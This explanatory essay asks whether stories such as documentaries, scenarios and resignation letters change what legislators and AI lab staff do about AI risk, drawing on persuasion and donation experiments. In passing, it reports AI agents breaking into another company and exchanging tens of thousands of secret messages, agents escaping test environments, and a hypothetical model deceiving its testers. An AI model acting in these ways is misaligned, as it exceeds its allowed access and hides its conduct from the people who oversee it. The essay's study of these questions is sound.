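# Do Persuasive Stories Change What Officials and AI Lab Staff Do About AI Risk?

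## What counts as a persuasive story, and what counts as an effect

AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes large-scale harm, including by escaping human control. Researchers and campaigners worried about it have published many technical arguments, but they also use stories, such as documentaries, scenarios that follow invented people through an AI catastrophe, and first-person accounts by staff who left AI companies. They hope stories will reach people whom arguments would not, including some whose jobs let them do something about the risk.

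Suppose a legislator watches a film about an AI system that goes rogue. Six months later she introduces a bill to restrict such systems and mentions the film in her speech. To know for certain whether the film mattered, we would have to observe the same legislator over the same six months without the film, which is impossible. Researchers can only look for a good substitute for that comparison, and the fact that the bill came after the film is a poor one.

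The events of 2026 show why. A documentary, *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, opened in cinemas in March. After its release, a string of AI-driven hacks and other incidents further alarmed people who study the subject, according to Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026). In one, AI agents from OpenAI broke into another technology company, Hugging Face. On 3 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban "superintelligence", roughly, AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive ability. Days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a public warning that went viral. Sanders and Casar unveiled the bill on 23 September (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026), with congressional elections due in November.

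In the Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, Sam Silverman, a communications adviser, calls Coxon's warning a wake-up call for politicians. The warning may have helped the bill get a hearing, but it can't explain why Sanders and Casar proposed the bill, because they had already announced it. The dates don't rule out the film's influence, but they aren't evidence for it either, since the hack and the approaching elections could each explain the proposal.

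On X, Sanders defended his bill by retelling the Hugging Face episode, including the agents' excited messages on finding one another, according to The Blaze's *Can this new Bernie Sanders bill stop 'superintelligence'?* (2026), an article in a conservative outlet hostile to the bill. The story may have moved him, or he may have already settled on a ban and wanted a vivid case for it. The economists Bardhi and Bobkova model a policy advocate who makes this kind of choice, deciding whether an anecdote or a statistic will better win over sceptical citizens. A story in a politician's speech is therefore weak evidence that the story changed the politician's mind, and the same doubt applies to the claim that a film influenced President Biden.

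### Narrative, episodic and statistical information

A narrative is an account of particular people and events in sequence, true or invented. In *When do stories change our minds?*, the sociologists Polletta and Redman (2020) add that in most stories somebody has a goal, something frustrates it, and the audience has to work out the larger point for itself. An argument, by contrast, states its reasons explicitly.

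Some advocacy groups use "narrative" more broadly. In FrameWorks Institute's *The features of narratives* (2021), it means a pattern of meaning that runs through many separate stories. "America is in a race with China" would be a narrative in that sense, and a powerful one in AI politics, but it has no characters or plot, and researchers cannot test it by showing it to half of a sample for ten minutes. Below, "narrative" has only the narrower meaning.

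Episodic information describes one person's or one group's experience. Cruz (2025), in *The Influence of Episodic Information on Political Elites*, describes it as detailed and told from a single viewpoint, whereas statistical information summarises many cases, usually as a rate or an average. Episodic information isn't always a narrative, because, as Polletta and Redman point out, a news item can quote an ordinary person vividly without telling that person's story. For example, one sentence from a frightened engineer is episodic information, while an account of how she became frightened and what she did next is also a narrative.

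*Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann, 2022) used both a statistic and a story to inform people who were guessing whether a product's reviews were good. The statistic was that 4 of 13 randomly selected reviews were positive. The story gave a single negative review and described the evening behind it, when a customer named Justin encountered stale-looking fish and a rude waiter. The story contains fewer data points than the statistic but far more detail.

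Information can include numbers without being statistical. Sanders wrote of more than 1,000 agents and tens of thousands of secret messages, but all of these figures describe one incident. A statistic on the same subject would be the share of test runs, across many models, in which agents get out of their test environment.

Real films mix narrative with other kinds of persuasion more than experimental texts do. *The AI Doc* tells the story of its director, Daniel Roher, who began work on it when he was about to become a father and wondered what world his children would inherit. It also includes interviews with executives, researchers and critics, who bring arguments and the authority of their positions. If viewers leave more worried than they arrived, the film has had an effect, but its narrative may have contributed little to it.

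### Five outcomes, from a click to a decision

Polletta and Redman complain that researchers on narrative persuasion have measured very different things, which makes their results hard to combine. For decisions about AI, it helps to order the outcomes by how close they are to a choice someone makes at work.

Engagement, meaning attention that someone can record, such as a click or a registration, lies farthest away. Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc*, a web page for people who have seen the film, offers a discussion guide to download and a link to a campaign, the Human Movement. A count of downloads would show that viewers wanted to know more, but not what they concluded. It would also include a lobbyist who downloaded the guide to prepare a rebuttal.

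Belief comes closer, but a talk can frighten a legislator and still leave him unsure what law to propose. Delaware Public Media's *Delaware lawmakers mull state response to AI at national legislator conference* (2026) reports that Eric Buckson, a Delaware state senator, heard the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton tell a conference of legislators in July 2026 that AI might stop obeying its programmers. Buckson called the prospect "scary", but he did not know how state lawmakers could legislate against it, and he worried that too much regulation would leave the United States behind.

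What the belief is about also matters. At a House roundtable described in AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), members raised fake pornography, energy use and chatbots handling government data, as well as the fear that humanity might be engineering its own destruction. A survey question about "concern over AI" would not distinguish between these, though only the last is plainly AI risk.

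The next kind of effect is stated intention, or what people say they will do. On 9 September Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced a Stop Rogue AI Act. A week later they had still not formally introduced it, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). In a study, the equivalent is a respondent who ticks a box to say she would write to her representative. Some who tick it will write, but the researcher usually does not find out which ones.

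A costly action is one that makes a person lose money, time, reputation or career prospects. Coxon's resignation, described in Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*, is a clear AI example because he gave up his post. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, publicly endorsed the Sanders bill while still employed by companies it would restrain. Their cases are harder to judge because the endorsement may hurt them at work, or their managers may not mind.

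The last kind of effect is a professional decision, a choice made in a job, under its duties and incentives. Sanders and Casar made one when they introduced their bill in Congress, and a laboratory head makes one by delaying a model. An action can be costly, professional, or both. Coxon's resignation was both. A donation to an AI safety charity costs the donor money but has nothing to do with the donor's job. Introducing a bill is a professional decision that may require little sacrifice from its sponsor and may even benefit them politically. The Los Angeles Times reported that possible presidential candidates were rushing out AI proposals of their own. The Sanders bill is also unlikely to pass, so its introduction may not lead to a law.

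People can reach a later outcome without going through the earlier ones. A legislator can sponsor a bill for electoral reasons without believing much of it, and an engineer can resign without ever clicking on a campaign link. An effect on engagement therefore does not establish an effect on decisions, which researchers have to measure directly.

### What the control group reads

Researchers usually make up for the missing comparison by randomising. Suppose they recruit 2,000 people and toss a coin for each to decide whether that person watches a film about AI. The people who don't watch it are the control group. Because only the coin decides, the two groups will be alike on average in everything else, including how worried they were beforehand. If they later differ by more than chance would produce, the film caused the difference. Researchers can't draw the same conclusion from cinema audiences,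 because people who buy a ticket for a film about AI risk tend to care about it already.

A result depends heavily on what the control group gets, which in the simplest design is nothing. EGAP's methods guide *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* describes experiments of this type, in which the treatment makes people think about a topic that the control group never sees. A difference between the groups may come from the story itself or just from being reminded that AI exists.

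Researchers often give the control group a placebo, a dull text on another subject, so that both groups have read something. Porter and Velez (2021), in *Placebo Selection in Survey Experiments*, reviewed published work and found that researchers use placebos inconsistently. They suggest averaging over many placebo texts, and they demonstrated this with 5,000 texts generated by GPT-2, an early language model.

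Other researchers give the control group an argument or a set of data on the same subject. This tests whether the story does more than a plain statement of the case, not just whether it has any effect. Suppose people rate their worry about AI from 0 to 10, and the average is 5.0 among those who read nothing, 5.9 among those who read a plain argument and 6.0 among those who watched the film. A press release could truthfully say that the film raised worry by a full point compared with reading nothing, or by a tenth of a point compared with reading the argument.

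To compare results from different scales, researchers divide such differences by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how much answers vary between people. If the SD in the invented example is 2.5, the film's effect is 0.4 SD compared with nothing and 0.04 SD compared with the argument.

If a story and an argument prove equally persuasive, both may have worked or neither may have. Comparing them with a group that reads nothing shows which, and Graeber and colleagues included such a group. They also acknowledge that nobody can say objectively how much information a story contains, which complicates any comparison between stories and statistics. Someone who reads about Justin's stale fish may reasonably suspect that other diners got stale fish too. When a story moves people more than a statistic does, they may be responding to its form or drawing sensible conclusions from its details.

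### Thirty per cent of what?

Suppose a study reports that a film raised petition signatures by 30 per cent. That is a relative effect, expressed as a proportion of the control group's signing rate. The absolute effect is the difference in percentage points between the signing rates of the film group and the control group. The figures in this table are invented.

| Outcome | Control group | Film group | Relative rise | Absolute rise |
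|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs a petition on AI | 4.0% | 5.2% | 30% | 1.2 points |
| Calls AI a serious danger | 40% | 52% | 30% | 12 points |

The petition result amounts to 12 additional signatures per 1,000 viewers, 948 of whom still did not sign. That could be worthwhile if the film costs little to show and the signatures have some influence, but it would be odd to say the film moves people to act.

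Small absolute effects are also hard to distinguish from chance. With 500 people in each group, the same rates mean 26 signatures against 20, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of 1.4 points to a rise of 3.8. Researchers would need roughly 4,800 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise of 1.2 points, but the United States Congress has only 535 voting members. An experiment on rare decisions by legislators can therefore easily miss a real but modest effect, so a null result from one deserves some caution.

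### Who decides, and under what conditions

A fairly small number of people make the decisions about AI risk. Legislators sponsor, amend and vote on bills, and their staff do much of the drafting. State legislators matter as well as members of Congress. Delaware Public Media cites a count of 150 AI-related state bills that became law in 2025. Presidents and agency officials decide what to enforce. The Frontier Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development when there is an "imminent catastrophic risk". At AI labs, leaders decide what to train and when to release it, while employees can object, refuse work or leave.

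All of these people have more at stake than a survey respondent, who loses nothing if a ban on superintelligence they support turns out to be a mistake. A legislator who votes for a moratorium has to respond publicly to the argument, made by House Speaker Mike Johnson, that it would give China the lead in AI. A laboratory head who delays a model may fall behind a competitor that does not.

Legislators also cannot pass laws alone. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* reports that in September 2026 ten representatives, several of them sponsors of AI bills, wrote to the House leadership asking it to take up AI legislation. The House was about to leave for a recess lasting through the elections, and Johnson cancelled the final day's votes. The absence of a law therefore doesn't show that a film failed to persuade a legislator, because it may have convinced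 her but not the committee chair.

Accountability to voters alarmed about AI may lead a legislator to sponsor a bill even if no story influenced that decision. An employee may also keep quiet about a fear that a story caused, because they are accountable to their employer. Scholz made clear that he was not speaking for Google DeepMind when he endorsed the Sanders bill.

Officials also hear competing messages, whereas a participant in an experiment usually reads one text, once, and answers straight away. Politicians, as Cruz notes, face constant attempts at influence from people with all kinds of motives, and they also have staff and regular reports to consult. Even advocates who share an alarm may want different things. On 15 September Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, spoke one after the other at the same Washington event, according to KPCW's *Bernie Sanders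 and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). Sanders wanted a permanent ban on superintelligence and a treaty with China, while Bannon wanted Chinese nationals out of the laboratories. Companies have access to officials too. A dozen congressional aides, some of them working for members who lead on AI, travelled to Austin to meet executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia and other firms that want Congress to override state AI rules, as Shaw (2026) reported in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*. An aide who watches a film about rogue AI may hear the case against regulation many times before she is asked to draft a clause.

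## Why stories might persuade, and why professionals might respond differently

A congressional aide who has often heard that regulation would give China the lead in AI can raise that objection when somebody argues for a ban on superintelligence. If she watches a film in which governments act too late, she may never think to raise it. Researchers on narrative persuasion usually explain this by transportation, or absorption in a story, which they measure by questionnaire.

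### Absorption and counter-arguing

People who notice an attempt to change their minds tend to resist it, usually by thinking of counterarguments. Someone absorbed in a plot may not notice the attempt, and so may think of fewer counterarguments. Characters can also reduce resistance. *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) describes the theory that viewers who feel connected to a character come to trust that character, and then accept claims they would otherwise dispute.

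Oschatz and Marker tested the theory by pooling 14 experiments that compared a story with a non-narrative message, such as the text of a doctor's brochure. As the theory predicts, stories were associated with more absorption, and absorption with more persuasion immediately afterwards. This is limited support because researchers cannot randomise absorption, and someone who already fears AI may find a film about it more gripping.

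It is easier to establish whether stories persuade at all, because researchers can randomise who gets one. *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) pooled studies that compared people who had received a story with people who had not. *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) pooled 63 comparisons from randomised experiments that tested film, television and radio against either no message or an unrelated one. Both papers report beliefs (what people think is true), attitudes (what they favour or oppose), intentions and behaviour separately. Braddock and Dillard reported correlations, which the table also shows in standard deviations (SDs), assuming equal group sizes.

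| Outcome | Braddock and Dillard, correlation | The same, in SD | Rahmani and colleagues, in SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Attitudes | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Intentions | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Behaviour | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.21 |

The older data are too limited to show that stories change behaviour more than opinion. Braddock and Dillard had 40 studies of attitudes but only five of behaviour, with 978 participants between them, and in the newer data behaviour moves least. Even so, 0.21 SD is not trivial. For something that 40 per cent of people do anyway, it would mean roughly ten more people in every hundred doing it.

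Most of these experiments concern subjects very different from AI. Of the 63 comparisons, 28 measured health outcomes and 22 measured stigma against groups such as migrants or people with HIV. Effects were larger on stigma than on other subjects, and smaller in field experiments than in laboratory and online ones. Rahmani and colleagues looked separately at priority, meaning how important people think an issue is, which is probably what AI campaigners most want to change in a legislator with a full agenda. The average effect on priority was positive, but so few studies had measured it that the result could be due to chance.

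All these figures compare receiving a story with receiving no relevant message. Rahmani and colleagues also had 14 comparisons between a story and a non-narrative message with equivalent content. The stories did slightly better, but not by enough to rule out chance. Oschatz and Marker found that stories had an advantage in attitudes and intentions, though not in beliefs. The results may differ because Rahmani and colleagues excluded studies that compared messages in different media, such as a filmed story and a written argument. Oschatz and Marker did not list this exclusion among their criteria, so some of the advantage they found may come from the difference in medium.

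A story's medium matters here because many of the best-known stories about AI are long written scenarios. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*, a meta-analysis of 25 studies, reports a small overall effect (a correlation of 0.063, or about 0.13 SD). Audio and video stories had a significant effect, but printed stories did not.

Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the main advantage of stories may be that people choose to watch them. Few members of the public would sit through a lecture on AI safety, but many will watch a film. This advantage should be smaller for an aide whose job requires her to read briefing papers even when they are dull.

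### What people remember the next day

Theories of persuasion disagree about how long a story's effect should last. According to one, it should fade quickly, because an absorbed viewer has not weighed the reasons, and opinions last longer when people have thought through the arguments for them. According to another, the effect should grow, because people keep thinking about a gripping story for days. Oschatz and Marker's results fit the second theory better. At later measurements, stories still had an advantage in attitudes and intentions. They also had one in behaviour, but that result comes from only seven comparisons.

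Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann's experiments, the source of the story about Justin and his stale fish, isolate the role of memory. Each participant saw three hypothetical products and guessed the chance that a randomly chosen review of each was positive. Participants knew that every possible share of positive reviews was equally likely, so the sensible starting guess was 50 per cent. They then received a story about one product, a statistic about another and nothing about the third, and guessed again the next day. Accurate guesses could win them $30, and the researchers warned them that the information would matter for the second round.

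Graeber and colleagues report that, in their main sample of 985 people, the statistic at first moved guesses 20.6 points away from 50 per cent and the story moved them 18.3 points. A day later, the statistic's effect had fallen to 5.6 points and the story's to 12.3. In the published version, they put the declines at 73 per cent for statistics and 32 per cent for stories. The participants had received no new information in between, so the difference must come from memory.

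When asked what they remembered, 61 per cent of participants correctly recalled that they had received a story and whether it was favourable. For statistics the figure was 27 per cent, and only 7 per cent could give the actual numbers. Among participants who remembered the information, the effects of stories and statistics lasted about equally well. This suggests that the effects of stories lasted because people could recall them. Recall did not depend much on emotion, as even neutral stories were recalled correctly in 49 per cent of cases.

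Graeber and colleagues attribute the difference to interference, in which similar memories get in each other's way. Review figures look much alike, while Justin's story is distinctive. The researchers' further experiments support this explanation. The advantage of stories grew when participants had to keep track of three products instead of one, and grew again with six. When they made the stories resemble one another, the stories' effect faded more. Asking people to imagine a typical review when they read a statistic made its effect last longer, even though the details they imagined were made up.

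These results could encourage a campaigner, but they also suggest that the tenth film about a rogue AI will be harder to remember than the first. They also come from guesses about product reviews over a single day, whereas a bill can take years.

*The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, a meta-analysis of health messages, links statistics with changes in beliefs and attitudes, and stories with changes in intentions. Its explanation is that beliefs depend more on reasoning and intentions more on feeling. The timing of measurement may also help explain the difference. In the product experiments, statistics initially influenced beliefs more than stories did, but became less influential than stories within a day. If health messages follow the same pattern, a researcher who measures beliefs straight after the message will find that statistics have the larger effect, while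 one who waits may find that stories do.

### Severe threats

Emotion may affect which kind of evidence persuades people. *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020) pooled 61 papers that compared anecdotes with statistics. Anecdotes were more influential than statistics when emotional engagement was high, as with a severe threat, a health issue or something that affected the reader personally. The reverse was true when the threat was mild, the issue was unrelated to health, or other people would bear the consequences.

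Whether AI risk counts as a severe personal threat depends on the audience. It does for anyone who accepts that AI could kill large numbers of people, but someone who thinks the idea far-fetched will see a remote technical question, for which statistics should work better. If the pattern holds for AI, stories will have their biggest advantage among people who are already worried, who are not the people campaigners most need to persuade. A legislator is also deciding largely on behalf of others, which again favours statistics. A researcher at an AI company who fears that her own work is dangerous is closer to the personal case.

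These predictions are tentative because the papers differ in many ways besides how emotional their subjects were, and any of those differences could contribute to the pattern. It is also unclear what would count as an anecdote or a statistic about an AI catastrophe. In an earlier paper, Freling et al. (2014) describe a suggestion that testimony has such emotional force because it lets people relive an event through someone who experienced it. No one has experienced an AI takeover, so advocates have to tell stories about smaller incidents or invent larger ones. Nobody can calculate how often advanced AI permanently escapes human control either. A story about AI risk therefore usually competes with an argument or an expert's forecast, so the research on anecdotes and statistics applies only loosely.

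### When one case is the better bet

In the explanations so far, anecdotes have an advantage because of the audience's feelings and faulty memory. Bardhi and Bobkova (2026), in *Anecdotes or Statistics?*, argue that an advocate may have good reason to prefer an anecdote even when the audience responds rationally. In their model, a policy affects citizens differently, but those with similar backgrounds can expect similar results.

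An invented example shows how this works. Three voters live one each in a city, a suburb and a village. Each expects a policy to make people in her area worse off by 1 point on some scale, and will support it only if she comes to expect a gain. Their uncertainty about the result in each area has a standard deviation of 1 point, and the results in any two areas have a correlation of 0.25. An advocate can show them either the city's result or the average of all three areas, and must choose before knowing either.

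Suppose the advocate chooses the city, and people there gain 1 point. That is 2 points better than expected, so the city voter changes her mind. The other two voters see the city as only a rough guide to their own areas, so they raise their expectations by a quarter of the surprise, from −1 to −0.5, and remain opposed. If the advocate had chosen the average and it had shown a gain of 1 point, all three voters would have expected to gain. Bardhi and Bobkova call this broader response to a statistic the umbrella effect.

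Good and bad results partly cancel out in an average, so it seldom differs much from what people expected. In the example, its SD is about 0.71 points, which gives it an 8 per cent chance of showing a gain, compared with 16 per cent for the city alone. Bardhi and Bobkova call this the wild-card effect. An advocate who needs one supporter therefore doubles her chances by using the city alone. If she needs two, she has a better chance with the average, because the city's result would have to be 4 SDs better than expected to win over anyone else.

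In the full model, too, the anecdote is better than the statistic when the advocate needs to persuade only a small enough group. If she can choose how many people to average over, her best evidence is a statistic about a group somewhat larger than the one she needs to persuade. Applied to Congress, this suggests using a vivid example to recruit a bill's first sponsor and broader evidence to win the vote.

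Two of the model's assumptions fit AI risk poorly. First, if a catastrophe would affect everyone equally, the results in the example's three areas would be perfectly correlated, so the average would vary as much as a single case and the anecdote would lose its advantage. Second, real advocates usually know how an anecdote ends before they decide to tell it. A campaigner who has followed a hundred AI incidents can choose the most alarming, and a lobbyist can choose one that engineers contained in an hour, so a legislator who knows this should discount both stories.

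### What to expect from people who decide at work

Each of these mechanisms could work differently on professionals. Their training gives them counterarguments and may also make it harder for them to become absorbed in a story. An engineer who sees a film's AI do something she knows is impossible will probably stop following the plot and start noting the mistakes.

Officials also seem to care how broad the evidence is. *All a-board* (2023), a paper about sharing research with school districts, describes a study of over 2,000 education professionals in state and local agencies. They valued findings from large samples and several sites, and changed their views more when they got a clear description of the research methods. But people can value large samples and still be moved by a single vivid case. These officials also wanted evidence from places like their own, which a well-chosen anecdote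 can supply.

Stories probably have less effect on officials who have staff, because those officials can rely on written notes instead of memory. Graeber and colleagues excluded participants who admitted writing the information down, which was necessary in a study of memory, but writing things down is much of what a legislator's staff does. A legislator can reread a statistic in a briefing note on the morning of the vote.

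Accountability could weaken a story's influence or merely hide it. A minister who has to defend a decision in public cannot justify it by saying that a film frightened her, so she may look for better reasons and drop the idea if she finds none. Or she may find reasons for what the film had already inclined her to do, and her speech would then cite statistics even though the film had decided the matter.

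One reason to expect professionals to respond to stories like everyone else is that they are overloaded. A legislator deals with far more than six subjects in a week, and the more subjects a person has to keep apart, the more their memories of them interfere with each other. Unless someone hands her the note at the right moment, she may remember the frightened engineer and forget the failure rate. Researchers have tested whether Chilean politicians, too, remember stories better. Politicians and engineers also spent years watching films and following characters before they learned their professions, and they may keep those habits at work.

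These accounts predict different results, so experiments could distinguish between them. If training protects professionals, they should react less than the public immediately after a story. If overload matters more, they might seem largely unaffected at first, and the story's advantage would appear days later, mainly among those without notes. Questioning officials only once, right after they read a text, can test only the first prediction.

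### What an invented scenario is evidence for

The main objection to generalising from fiction is that the author decides what happens. A made-up story about an AI escaping from a laboratory therefore contains no information about how likely an escape is, but a reader may remember it as though it were a real case. A true anecdote is better evidence, even if an advocate has carefully selected it, because it shows that something happened at least once.

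Each event added to a scenario makes it easier to picture but less likely to come true. If a story has ten steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of following from the last, the chance that all ten happen is about 11 per cent. Yet people often judge a detailed version of a story to be more likely than a simpler one. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy and have found it even among professional forecasters.

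A story has to happen in some year, and some readers of *AI 2027* evidently remembered the year and forgot the range of probabilities its writers had given. The scenario, by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, places an "intelligence explosion", a runaway acceleration in AI progress, in late 2027. On the group's blog, a sceptical reader accused one of its writers of having told everyone that they had a year or two left. The writer objected that the group had always given a range of probabilities, and that his own median estimate had been 2028 and a colleague's 2030 or later. The reader answered that many other people had also taken 2027 as a confident prediction.

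Unlikely scenarios can nevertheless be useful, because they can expose gaps in a plan. Suppose a company promises to stop training any model that deceives its testers. Someone writes a scenario in which testers find signs of deception on a Friday, a competitor is due to release its model on Monday, and the chief executive says the signs are ambiguous. The promise does not specify who decides whether the evidence is good enough. That gap exists even if the scenario never happens, and the company can fix it without knowing how likely the scenario is. It would need some idea of the probability to decide how much money to spend on the fix.

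The same AI Futures Project writer defends scenarios on these grounds. He thinks a plan is weaker if it works only when some major actor goes strongly against its incentives. A reader objected that governments often act on ego or whim, so a plan that fails this test might still work. The writer partly agreed, saying that a plan could rely on a president's irrationality if its author argued that the president would probably be irrational in the way the plan needs. Another reader thought that many scenarios skip the harder question of who has the authority to pause development, check compliance or enforce a rule while companies are racing.

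To find such gaps, an official has to treat the scenario as a test and keep stopping to ask whether a character could really do that and what her own agency would do next. Absorption is thought to suppress this kind of questioning. If she is absorbed in the story, she is likely to finish it more frightened but without having asked who should have stopped the training run.

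## Donation experiments: stories against arguments, with real money

A viewer frightened by a film may still do nothing about it. To test whether a story makes people give something up, researchers usually ask for donations, because they can randomise what people read and then count what they give. None of the experiments below is about AI. Most concern extreme poverty, and the participants are members of the public, not officials. These experiments are still the best-controlled evidence on whether stories lead people to make sacrifices.

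### Mamtha and the sand mine

*Engaging Charitable Giving* (Schwitzgebel, McVey and May, 2022) describes four experiments in which people online read a story about a child helped by charity, an argument for giving, both, or a control text. The control text was either a passage from a middle-school physics book or a description of charities.

Schwitzgebel, a philosopher, reprints the first story and argument in *Narrative Stories Are More Effective Than Philosophical Arguments in Convincing Research Participants* (2022). The story is a true one about Mamtha, a ten-year-old whose father is in debt after a drought. A broker promises him farm work, but the family ends up enslaved in a sand mine, where the owner beats him for asking about wages. After two years, a charity and local officials rescue them, and Mamtha returns to school, hoping to become a doctor. The argument follows the philosopher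 Peter Singer. Its central premise is that people ought to prevent something bad whenever they can without sacrificing anything nearly as important. Donating to effective aid agencies meets that condition, so not donating is wrong.

In the first experiment, participants only said how much they would donate if someone offered them $10. In the other three, they had a one-in-ten chance of receiving $10 and had to commit in advance to how much of it they would donate. The results hardly changed between the first experiment and the second, although real money could have made a large difference, since a generous answer to a hypothetical question costs nothing.

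Schwitzgebel and McVey published preliminary figures for the second experiment, which had 918 participants. The control group, which read a physics text, pledged $3.97 on average, readers of the argument $4.17, readers of the story $4.70 and readers of both $5.04. (The statistical output only numbers the groups, but the reported tests show which is which.) The standard deviation (SD) was about $3.24, so the story raised pledges by 0.23 SD over the control group. The argument raised them by 0.06 SD, which could easily be chance.

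Pledges were 53 cents higher in the story group than in the argument group, but these figures don't quite establish that the story was more effective. The confidence interval runs from 23 cents in the argument's favour to $1.28 in the story's. It is wide partly because it allows for several comparisons at once, but an ordinary test of this one pair, calculated from the same figures, also falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The evidence for the story is stronger when the two groups that read it are combined, as in a further analysis by Schwitzgebel and McVey. Adding the argument to the story raised pledges by another 34 cents, which could also be due to chance, so the combination did no detectable harm.

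The later experiments used more stories and more arguments, with roughly 200 to 300 people in each group. Every group that read a story tended to give about $1 more than the control group, but some groups that read only an argument also gave more. In the fourth experiment, a few of the arguments raised donations about as much as some of the stories. Schwitzgebel said this surprised him, because his arguments had consistently failed before.

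### Arguments that raised donations

Another team had already found an argument that seemed to work. Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior*, offered American adults a chance of winning $100 and asked how much of it they would give away. They had 975 participants after removing people who had rushed or failed attention checks. They began their argument with a child drowning in a shallow pond, whom almost everyone thinks we should save, and then explained our weaker concern for distant children as a leftover from evolution in small groups. For the emotional appeal, they showed a photograph of Aisha, a girl in Chad, with a few lines about her. A control group saw no appeal.

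The control group pledged $35.66, readers of the argument $41.83 and people who saw Aisha $45.51. The two appeals did not differ significantly, but this doesn't show that they were equally good, because the figures are compatible with Aisha raising anywhere from $3 less than the argument to $10 more. In the main analysis, the argument's advantage over no appeal is significant only because Lindauer and colleagues used a one-tailed test, which can detect a difference only in the direction they had predicted. A second test, based on the ranking of pledges, supports that advantage somewhat better.

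Aisha's appeal is also barely a story. Readers learn that donations helped her, but not what happened to her before or after. The experiment compares an argument with episodic information, so it provides little evidence about narratives like Mamtha's. As with Mamtha, combining the two appeals gave no reliable advantage. People who read the argument before Aisha's appeal gave the most, at $47.40, although Lindauer and colleagues had expected the other order to work better.

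Schwitzgebel wondered whether his own arguments had failed because he and his co-authors had written them badly. He and the psychologist Fiery Cushman offered a $1,000 prize, half of it for charity, for an argument that would raise donations without telling a story, naming a real person or describing anything vividly. They received 90 entries and tested 20 of them on about 2,500 people, as Schwitzgebel recounts in Nautilus. They then tested the best five again, with about 335 readers for each argument and 471 for the physics text, which served as the control. Readers of all five arguments pledged clearly more than the control group, averaging between $3.32 and $3.98 of a possible $10, compared with $2.58.

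In the winning entry, Singer and Lindauer explained that $25 can prevent someone from going blind from trachoma, an eye infection, and asked readers how much they would pay to save their own child's sight. They wrote that most people would pay $25,000 or more if they could, and that a poor child's suffering must matter more than a thousandth as much as their own child's. Because the argument involves parents imagining their child going blind, its success doesn't show that reasoning works without emotion.

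In *Contest Winner! A Philosophical Argument That Effectively Convinces Research Participants to Donate* (2020), Schwitzgebel reports that participants were asked, after deciding on their gifts, how persuasive they had found the text and whether it had made them give more. Only the winning argument scored detectably higher on these questions than the physics passage. The other four arguments had raised donations by 74 cents to $1.28, but most of their readers apparently did not notice. Interviews could miss influence in the same way, since a legislator who says that a film did not influence her may also be mistaken.

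Schwitzgebel, Cushman and two colleagues later tested all 90 entries on 8,982 people. Their preprint, *Philosophical arguments can boost charitable giving*, reports that arguments did better when they mentioned children, described what a gift would achieve, or stressed that a small sacrifice could bring a large benefit. Appeals to the reader's self-interest and replies to counterarguments did not help. The researchers randomized which argument each person read, but not which features each argument combined, so these are only correlations. An early analysis, Schwitzgebel's *What Types of Argument Convince People to Donate to Charity?* (2024), found the largest difference for appeals to equality, which only four arguments made. The preprint, however, lists the equivalence of persons among the less predictive features.

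The most successful of the 90 arguments, with an average pledge of $4.88, borrowed much of Lindauer and colleagues' text about the drowning child. Its adapter added that $5 could save a life by buying a mosquito net. One net might save a child, but Lindauer and colleagues cite an estimate of about $3,340 for each malaria death prevented. Readers had no way to know this, and the experiment rewarded the argument for the money it raised, whether or not readers came away with an accurate idea of what saving a life costs. Only about 100 people read each entry, so luck probably also contributed to the top result.

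### Testimony against facts

The clearest result in favour of stories comes from three more recent experiments by Vieira, Wiegmann and Horvath (2025), reported in *Altruistic Behavior in Charitable Giving*. The experiments were pre-registered, meaning the researchers recorded their plans before collecting the data. They asked participants to donate to a programme that gives cash directly to people in need. Some participants first read the testimony of an identified recipient, some a Singer-style argument and some the numerical results of an evaluation of a cash programme. Of two other groups, one imagined being a reasonable donor and the other a suffering recipient.

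All five groups gave significantly more than the control group, and readers of the testimony gave significantly more than each of the others. Vieira and colleagues thus found a direct advantage for a story over an argument, which Schwitzgebel and McVey's figures had left in doubt. Readers of the numerical results also gave a surprisingly large amount, apparently slightly more than readers of the argument.

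Vieira and colleagues then tested whether the size of the numbers affected donations. One version described a highly effective programme and another a programme that had barely helped, and both raised about the same amount. The figures apparently persuaded readers who had not taken in their size, perhaps because people take any figures as a sign that somebody has checked. An official who treated a briefing this way would fund a nearly useless programme as readily as an excellent one. An experiment in which a statistic persuades people therefore does not necessarily show that they understood it.

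### One identified child

Lindauer and colleagues based Aisha's appeal on research into the identifiable victim effect, the claim that people give more to help one identified person than a group described in numbers. Charities have taken this idea seriously, as have people who advise campaigners to illustrate AI risk with individual people.

In the best-known experiment, *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007), 121 people at a university in Pennsylvania each received $5 for filling in a survey about technology. Each then received a letter asking for a donation to Save the Children. Some letters contained facts and figures about hunger in Africa, and others contained a photograph and short description of one girl. People who saw the girl gave $2.83 on average, compared with $1.17 for those who read the figures. The difference is roughly 0.8 SD, far larger than any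 in the experiments on stories and arguments.

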